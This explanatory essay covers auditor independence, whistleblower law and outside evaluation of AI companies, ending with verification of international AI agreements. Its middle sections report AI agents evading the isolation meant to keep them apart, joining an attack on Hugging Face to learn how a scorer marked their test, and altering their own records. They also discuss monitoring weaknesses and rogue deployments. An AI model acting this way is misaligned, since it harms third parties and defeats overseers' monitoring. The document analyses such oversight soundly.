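Beim advised the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up, and in October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience in bank compliance. It stationed her at Goldman Sachs and dismissed her after seven months. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica reported on the recordings with the radio programme This American Life.

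Segarra was assigned to find out whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. One Goldman executive told examiners there was "no one policy per se", and another said the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no policy that met the Fed's guidance. She and another examiner who was present said that specialists stationed at other banks agreed. Then a colleague pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Two outside experts told ProPublica that the code would not meet the guidance.

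In a recorded meeting, Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, pressed Segarra to say that the bank had the basic pieces of a policy but needed to improve it greatly. She refused to change her conclusion, though she said her superiors could overrule it once she had submitted it. Silva dismissed her a week later.

The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, not because she raised concerns. It rejects the allegations about its integrity. It says it has acted on Beim's recommendations and gives staff several ways to express disagreement. Goldman says it has long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts and that Segarra's claim was plainly wrong. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under, but did not decide whether she was right.

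The recordings partly support her managers' complaints, since she could be blunt and sometimes interrupted people. Part of the dispute was whether an inadequate policy counts as a policy, and reasonable people could differ on that. But anyone relying on the Fed's final assessment needed to know that its own specialist disagreed. If the Fed had let her submit her conclusion and then overruled it, its records would have contained both views.

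A second dispute shows how examiners can become deferential for fear of losing information. In January 2012, Goldman told them about a deal to hold some shares for the Spanish bank Santander in return for a fee. The deal helped Santander meet its capital requirements early. Silva thought it was "legal but shady". After the team questioned Goldman about it, one examiner worried that pushing harder would discourage the bank from volunteering such news. The law required Goldman to answer the Fed's questions, but examiners can't ask about a deal they don't know about.

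ProPublica later noted that two senators had called for hearings and that Goldman was reportedly tightening its rules on employees' trading. One examiner's experience at one bank can't show how common such disputes were, but it fits what dozens of her colleagues had told Beim.

Close access may still be worth some deference. Suppose a visiting examiner has c = 0.5, d = 0.6 and r = 0.95, so c·d·r is about 0.29. An examiner who works inside the bank might raise both c and d to 0.9, and would then do better as long as r stayed above about 0.35. These figures are invented, but they suggest that regulators should try to protect candour before they give up close access. They could have on-site examiners report to someone who doesn't deal with the bank every day.

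### Employees as observers

Employees know things a visiting auditor is unlikely to find, such as which meeting really decided a release or which worrying result never reached the written report. They are also there when the auditor is not, so a company can't easily stage its behaviour for them. But most see only part of the company, and some have grievances or hope for a job elsewhere. An employee's account is therefore often most useful as a guide to where an investigator should look, as Pasechnik's was for the visitors to the Soviet institutes.

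For employees, reporting is again the weak step. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* describes a June 2024 letter from 13 current and former workers at leading AI companies. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Shortly before, Vox had revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by the term and that OpenAI had removed it from recent exit documents.

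Such terms can greatly reduce what outsiders learn. Suppose ten employees know about a violation and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 89%. If the threat of losing money or a career cuts each person's chance to 1%, that chance falls to 10%.

The same threats make silence less reassuring. An audience that starts with a 0.5 belief in compliance and hears nothing from the ten employees should raise that belief to about 0.90 in the first case but only to 0.53 in the second. Real employees influence one another, so the true figures could be higher or lower. A company can also tell fewer people, but withholding information from safety staff would make their work harder.

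### What the law protects

California's SB 53 limits some of these threats. According to the text on CounselStack, the law bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses certain dangers or violations, and from using a contract or policy to prevent such disclosures. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

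To be protected, according to FindLaw, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

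Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition quite narrow. A software engineer who happens to see colleagues deleting test logs might not qualify.

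The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* interprets the law more broadly, as protecting all employees who report a violation, but only covered employees who report a danger that breaks no law. The new section mentions only covered employees for both kinds of report, so the wider protection probably comes from California's general whistleblower law. The institute adds that these rules apply only to people whose employment contracts are governed by California law.

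The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and lets employees who win a lawsuit recover their legal fees. But Tech Policy Press objects that the law lacks a proper time limit for claims and proper remedies. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, find the protections inadequate as written, though they think the state could make up for this through interpretation.

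The list of people an employee may approach leaves out journalists and independent evaluators. An employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a hidden test result would therefore have to rely on another law, or on the evaluator's contract with the company, for protection. European law is broader in this respect. The EU's AI Act applies the general Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations, and the directive protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example if they have already reported a problem to the authorities and nobody has acted on it. It also covers contractors and former workers.

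### The evidence for each remedy

Paying auditors from a common pool removes the client's control over the fee. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that this can work alongside random assignment and checks, but there is no evidence from it that pooled payment works alone. Brundage and colleagues urge researchers to explore alternatives to payment by the client. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between industry and audit jobs, and use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor.

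Rotation is meant to stop an auditor from getting too close to a client. Gujarat already had its three-year limit when auditors were misreporting most violations, and the New York Fed typically moved its examiners every few years. Rotation was clearly not enough in either case, though both might have done worse without it. When the company chooses the next auditor, rotation may just give more firms a reason to seem lenient. It also loses the knowledge that the outgoing auditor took time to acquire. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of companies' auditors, but Congress left it out of its 2002 accounting reform, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act.

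Checks by a second auditor make a false reading more likely to be caught. If each reading has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies one reading at each of 15 plants has only about a 4% chance of escaping every check. Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that the threat of back-checks matters by itself. After a surprise back-check at one plant under the old system, the auditor reported more accurately at other plants under that system, even though the plants still chose and paid their auditors. The colleges that did the back-checks never audited plants of this kind, so they weren't competing with the auditors for clients. An AI evaluator that checks a rival's work might have reason to find fault, or to be lenient in the hope of similar treatment.

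The remaining proposal is a body to oversee the auditors. Sarbanes–Oxley created one for the accountants who audit public companies, and it can decide who may audit, investigate auditors and fine them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI, which would have its standards approved by government and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator had a comparable power long before the experiment, but auditors kept filing false reports because hardly anyone checked their readings. An AI oversight body would therefore need its own access to models and logs to check auditors' work. It would also need funding that neither developers nor auditors could cut off.

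## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have seen only what AI developers chose to show them, on terms each developer negotiated for itself. METR's work with developers in 2023 consisted of testing models, and METR has said it was not an audit. Such tests can show what a model does but very little about how its developer behaves.

Testing before release remained the usual arrangement. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that the teams could use their own methods. The GPT-5 tests covered risks including deception, hacking and the ability to work for long periods without help.

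In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but had reservations about parts of the argument. Such a reviewer can examine whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which a test score alone can't settle, but the reviewer starts from evidence that the company picked.

### Looking at companies as well as models

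For four weeks in February and March 2026, METR studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. Each also shared private information about how it used and monitored AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to stop.

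METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which of its secrets METR could use in the public one. Until it made that decision, a company could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not announce that it had left.

A company could therefore read METR's findings about it and then withdraw without the public knowing it had taken part. Four companies finished, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth started. Suppose seven had joined and the three with the worst findings had left. METR's account of the other four could be accurate and still give too favourable a picture of the industry. Nobody could hold the departures against the three companies either, because outsiders couldn't distinguish them from companies that METR had never approached.

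The four rival companies might not have taken part without the option to exit silently. METR says it offered the option partly to keep good working relationships with them, and it acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It hoped to run a similar exercise in late 2026 and wants future ones to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

Two other exercises examined the software that companies use to monitor their AI agents for misconduct. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes one at Anthropic, where a METR researcher worked for several weeks with access to internal systems. The researcher found weaknesses in the monitoring but judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

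The other was at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

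A test of a released model would probably have missed these weaknesses, because the monitoring software runs inside the company. Such findings can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the exercise, and the researchers assessed it only as it stood on or before 21 July.

### Six days with the Hugging Face records

During the same weeks, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These 700 seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer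 would mark their test, and less to steal the answers.

The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they tried to conceal it, and how they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, whether OpenAI had investigated properly, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

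The original plan was for one two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts, then the full set of 1.2 million entries late on the last day. In their draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was and had little time to study the larger sets. OpenAI invited them back for two more days.

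On the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board to measure the gaps in the transcripts. They searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each message, which they should have found every time if the transcripts were complete. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found authors for only three of them. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

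OpenAI responded by collecting about 1,200 transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. The investigators returned for a third visit on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days and about 1,300 transcripts. This time they could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, although in six cases they couldn't find the exact action. If agents in the set had written only 95% of all messages, a sample of 100 would have had at most one miss about 4% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the set was missing very few of the agents that posted. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the investigators estimated that they covered a bit over 90% of activity on the board.

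The investigators could check each set of records against the other, as with the logs and electricity figures in South Africa. Filling the gaps mattered because an act that only one agent recorded had roughly a three in ten chance of appearing in the smaller set of transcripts and about a nine in ten chance in the larger one. Some agents had also altered small parts of their own records, which the investigators discovered only on the third visit.

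Better coverage gave the investigators more text than they could read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another described an agent's conduct without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. Using another company's model would have removed this particular doubt, but OpenAI would probably have had to let a competitor's system read its records.

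They nevertheless argue that they could not have done the work in that time without AI. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. METR did not accept payment for the investigation.

### Which of OpenAI's statements the investigators could check

Other evidence supported some of what OpenAI told the investigators. OpenAI said the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts showed the agents losing access then, and Hugging Face independently said it cut them off that day.

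Other OpenAI statements received a weaker check. OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. It also estimated that the main message board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages agents had sent through the same internal system. The estimate was consistent with what Wijk and colleagues knew, but they did not examine it carefully.

The investigators could not test several other statements by OpenAI. It said that 26 June was the first time a model had gained administrator rights on that system, and that nothing critical to the incident happened in the next ten days. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the system and, it says, erased the messages on it. They also couldn't question the model that made up about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it off. OpenAI said its own researchers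 couldn't use it either.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day as theirs. They had not seen it beforehand and did not confirm what it claimed.

These limits matter because OpenAI later pointed to independent reports when California accused it of a lack of transparency. The investigation supports OpenAI on transparency, since the company shared more than a thousand transcripts and twice provided further access when outsiders found gaps. It gives OpenAI much less support against the charge of carelessness. The investigators learned a great deal about what the agents did, but their agreement did not cover whether the company should have been able to stop them.

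### The September promises

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to have outside evaluators work inside the company continuously. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. This would let them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which the earlier exercises had hardly examined. But Anthropic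 added that many details were unsettled, including what evaluators could see and how they would report it.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also evaluate other developers and that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks.

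More than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on the day Anthropic announced the partnership, and the number later passed 200. They wanted embedded evaluators to be independent of the companies in ownership and control, to have no other significant business with them, and to receive no payment that depends on what they find. They also wanted the evaluators to have broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

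Direct payment from Anthropic doesn't break these conditions if Accenture gets the same fee whatever it finds. But it gives Accenture much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, though a firm of its size can better afford to lose a client. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it may want to stay on good terms with AI developers.

Anthropic was in talks with METR, a non-profit evaluator, about a role that METR would fund itself. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. The few people who can evaluate frontier models tend to know the people who build them, so disclosing such links may be more realistic than finding evaluators who have none.

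### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei also promised evaluators the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". The two companies' earlier agreements with evaluators had given the companies more power over publication.

| Work | What the company could do | What readers can learn about omissions |
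|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its private information, or leave without notice | METR mentions a redaction only if it thinks it highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review the text and refuse to approve it | They know that OpenAI approved the text |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Redact anything private except the scope and terms of the work | The evaluators describe redactions in agreed words and say whether anything else important is missing |
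| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot at OpenAI, published in October 2026 | Receive the full 61-page report and redact a broad public summary | The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |

Evaluators' control over publication has not steadily increased. METR regarded its report on the four companies as an improvement because none of them could veto it. The companies saw a draft a week ahead, and METR made small changes in response. A month later, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the model's raw reasoning, a version of the model without the usual safeguards, and answers to questions about its claims. Nothing suggests that OpenAI suppressed a finding, but readers would have had no way to know if it had.

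OpenAI had good reason to keep details of the weaknesses in its monitoring private. Hiding the fact that findings were redacted is harder to justify, because an evaluator can say that it left out two serious findings without describing either. In the Hugging Face report, for example, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked every paraphrase, so readers know where the original wording is missing.

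The evaluators also withhold some information voluntarily. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim about a company if the claim was neither solid nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Wijk and colleagues changed the emphasis and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They admit that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident affected some of their decisions about what to include.

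METR and Wijk et al. stand by their conclusions, and readers know about these pressures only because the evaluators chose to disclose them. Since the evaluators had reasons to keep quiet, their criticisms are more believable, but a lack of criticism is weak evidence that a company did well.

The companies and the evaluators soon argued over what "editorial independence" meant. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

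Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it would keep the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

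Neither reply fully rebuts the story. Anthropic's exception for new firms goes against Amodei's promise, and it applies to the evaluators in the weakest position to object. OpenAI's description fits the Hugging Face report much better than the monitoring pilot, where METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions independently.

The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working for a second at the same time. Another was to have company employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Both would reduce the risk of leaks, but an evaluator with only one client at a time would depend more on that client, and staff might speak less freely with a colleague listening.

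### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he says nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking trade secrets, which he denies.

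OpenAI gives a different account in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers had written a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, and OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

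Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the violations publicly and the researchers say it didn't describe them privately either. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who gives an evaluator a useful document may break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce that rule honestly or use it as an excuse. A written list of what staff may share with an embedded evaluator would make it easier to tell honest enforcement from an excuse.

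OpenAI's remaining staff have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over how they handled information. At least two of them say OpenAI gave their contact with outsiders as the reason. Wang warned that others who raise concerns or work closely with safety groups could be next. Employees who believe her will tell evaluators less, even if she is wrong about why OpenAI dismissed her. California's SB 53 may not reassure them, since its list of people whom staff may safely approach does not include evaluators.

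### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Time or material | Main limit |
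|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can redact evidence |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's training runs | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |
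| METR | Misconduct that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The scope is narrower than METR proposed, and a second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

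Apollo's assessment takes far more working time than the Hugging Face investigation, about 500 days (six people for four months) compared with 18 on site in the summer. An audit at AAL-2 would also take months. METR can choose what to look for within the training run and can test versions of the model from different stages. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, has described the access as deep, which seems right for the material each agreement covers.

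Apollo's agreement also sets out four claims that are specific enough to refute. The claims are that OpenAI's training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The newsletter thezvi quotes Apollo as promising two reports with its methods, conclusions and limits, including any questions it could not assess.

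The claim about internal use will be the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that something never happened. Access covers only the models and periods that OpenAI and Apollo agree on, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A clean result would be stronger if Apollo could sample records and measure what was missing, as the investigators did in August.

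OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically impractical, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. But a record of how training encouraged bad behaviour could be both unfavourable and a trade secret. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that limits on publishing evidence could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. Apollo is at least allowed to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

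Under the agreement, OpenAI approves in advance the staff whom Apollo may interview, and Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a model misbehaved in June. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

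This is fairer to readers than the silent exit, because they will know that OpenAI declined to confirm something. They may reasonably think worse of OpenAI for that, although the engineer could also have been mistaken. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and people with grudges. But if only a few people knew about the incident, asking OpenAI to confirm it could reveal who had talked, which is a serious drawback so soon after the three dismissals.

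Critics say the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. These messages would be valuable because they are working records that nobody wrote for an evaluator. They also contain personal matters and unrelated secrets, which would justify limits on what evaluators can search but not necessarily a complete ban. The three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat. Balesni recalls that in the week he left, evaluators were bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

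OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It adds that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Apollo calls its agreement an ambitious first step towards broader access. thezvi criticizes the gap between the promise and the terms, but still considers the four evaluators credible and the investigations worthwhile. It also points out that OpenAI allowed them voluntarily.

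Although OpenAI's defence is reasonable for a pilot, the critics are right that the evaluators don't have the employee-like access Altman promised. Unlike most employees, these evaluators can't talk to staff without prior approval or read any staff messages. Anthropic's matching promise is harder to judge because the company had not settled the terms when it chose Faculty.

All four first assessments are about models and the tests and safeguards around them, and none is mainly about whether OpenAI's managers follow the company's own safety rules. Transluce's second assessment would come closest, because OpenAI intends to share information about how test results affect its decisions to release a model. OpenAI and Transluce have said they intend to carry it out in early 2027.

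## Whether rival states could check each other's AI claims

The evaluators inside OpenAI don't compete with the company, but a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would work for a rival government. That government might use what the inspector saw to copy American methods or plan an attack on the building.

An adversary's inspectors would have some advantages over a hired auditor, because they would want to find violations and would report to their own government. Detection and reporting should therefore both be strong when that government is the audience. Other audiences would have more reason to doubt the inspectors' findings. If the United States announced that its inspectors had caught China cheating, Brazil could not easily tell whether China had violated the agreement or the United States wanted an excuse to leave it. Coverage is likely to be the weakest step, because a state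 can hide things anywhere in its territory and jail people who reveal them.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

A state that promises not to build a weapon can try to build it while claiming the work is civilian. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine when this danger prevents arms control. They rate each technology on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they put it, and how fast they could convert it. Heavy guns and armour distinguish battleships from cargo ships, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

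Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. A widely used technology is riskier to inspect because inspectors could also see much else that the state wants to hide. This worsens Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Agreements face few obstacles. | Warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. |
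| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material. States accept intrusive inspections of a narrow range of sites. | Cyber weapons, drones and modern spacecraft. Agreements nearly always fail. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". They studied 24 technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed position over time. Five cases were in the dead zone, and only one of those produced an agreement, the poorly verified 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

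Space technology moved into the dead zone between the 1960s and the late 1970s. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, so the United States accepted a 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, although the two governments agreed to missile inspections in 1987.

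Missiles, by contrast, became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make the SALT I agreement possible, independently of better satellites. But satellites improved in the same few years, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed.

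They expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket could plan them for an army, and the difference might be visible only in the code. But an inspector who studied the code could also learn about many other products and weapons that depend on it.

This is a forecast from the article's conclusion, not one of the 29 cases. The cases exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, as much military AI does. Five cases are few to generalise from, and Vaynman and Volpe knew how the negotiations had ended when they placed each technology, though they published their criteria. The history of missiles shows that a technology's position can change.

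For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they possess. For example, two states could agree not to attack each other's hospitals with AI. Each could judge compliance by whether attacks happened, but would learn of a violation only after an attack.

### Checking the computers

The main verification proposals avoid part of this problem by checking for specialised chips, which are easier to find than a model. Training the most capable models takes thousands of these chips, which come from few factories and use a lot of electricity. Nuclear inspectors benefit from a similar bottleneck in the production of enriched uranium and plutonium.

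*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of checks on large-scale AI work. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A violator would have to evade all six. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation and the layers failed independently, that would happen on average once in 64 attempts. Such independence is hard to achieve, because a secret data centre would escape the chip features and both kinds of monitoring device at once, leaving only the layers that rely on people.

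At a declared data centre, the technical checks might work like this:

1. The operator declares what work its chips are doing.
2. Devices on the network cables record the data passing between groups of chips. The operator keeps the recordings but gives the inspector a short code calculated from each one, which would no longer match if anyone altered the recording.
3. The inspector picks some of the recorded work at random.
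4. A computer that both sides trust repeats that work and reports only whether the results match.
5. Sensors measure the chips' electricity use, to look for work that the recordings leave out.

If the operator had disguised 5% of the work, repeating 100 randomly chosen pieces would expose at least one false piece more than 99% of the time. As with the information barriers for warheads, the inspector would not have to see the model or its training data, but both sides would have to trust the computer that repeats the work.

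*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also concentrates on large-scale computing and treats verification more as something states could achieve with further research than as something they could do today.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extreme danger, has proposed much stricter limits. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would also require anyone with a group of more than 16 advanced chips, or the equivalent, to keep them at a monitored site.

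MIRI might want the second limit to be so low because a larger hidden cluster could reach 10^24 operations quickly. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about five years to reach that total, while 1,000 would take about a month. Those 1,000 chips might need only one or two megawatts of power, so they would be much harder to spot by satellite than a giant data centre. Inspectors would therefore have to follow chips from the factory onwards and account for those sold before the agreement.

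Using features inside chips to check claims is also difficult because each side might suspect the other's chips of containing a hidden way to spy on it or fake results. American chips can't provide evidence about work done on Chinese ones. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China is trying to build its own chip industry, though he thinks it is many years behind.

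| Check | What it could show | What it could miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and sales records | Large data centres and where chips went | Small sites, smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Governments already use both |
| Features inside chips | Which work a chip did | Chips without the feature, or ones the host has tampered with | Basic versions exist, but need much stronger protection against a state |
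| Network recordings and repeated work | Whether declared work matches what the chips did | Undeclared sites, and dangerous work with an innocent label | Needs development |
| Electricity sensors | Signs that chips did extra work | What the extra work was | Sensors exist, but the method needs testing |
| Visiting inspectors | How many chips are present, and whether seals are intact | Anything the host moved before the visit | Familiar from other treaties, but AI sites need new procedures |
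| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects, and how managers made decisions | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to say | Methods exist, but a rival's inspectors have no agreed right to use them on AI staff |

States could begin by declaring their large data centres and letting inspectors count the chips. Inspectors would find it much harder to verify what the chips had done without exposing the work, and RAND's proposal lists many open technical problems.

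### Tests and decisions behind the computing records

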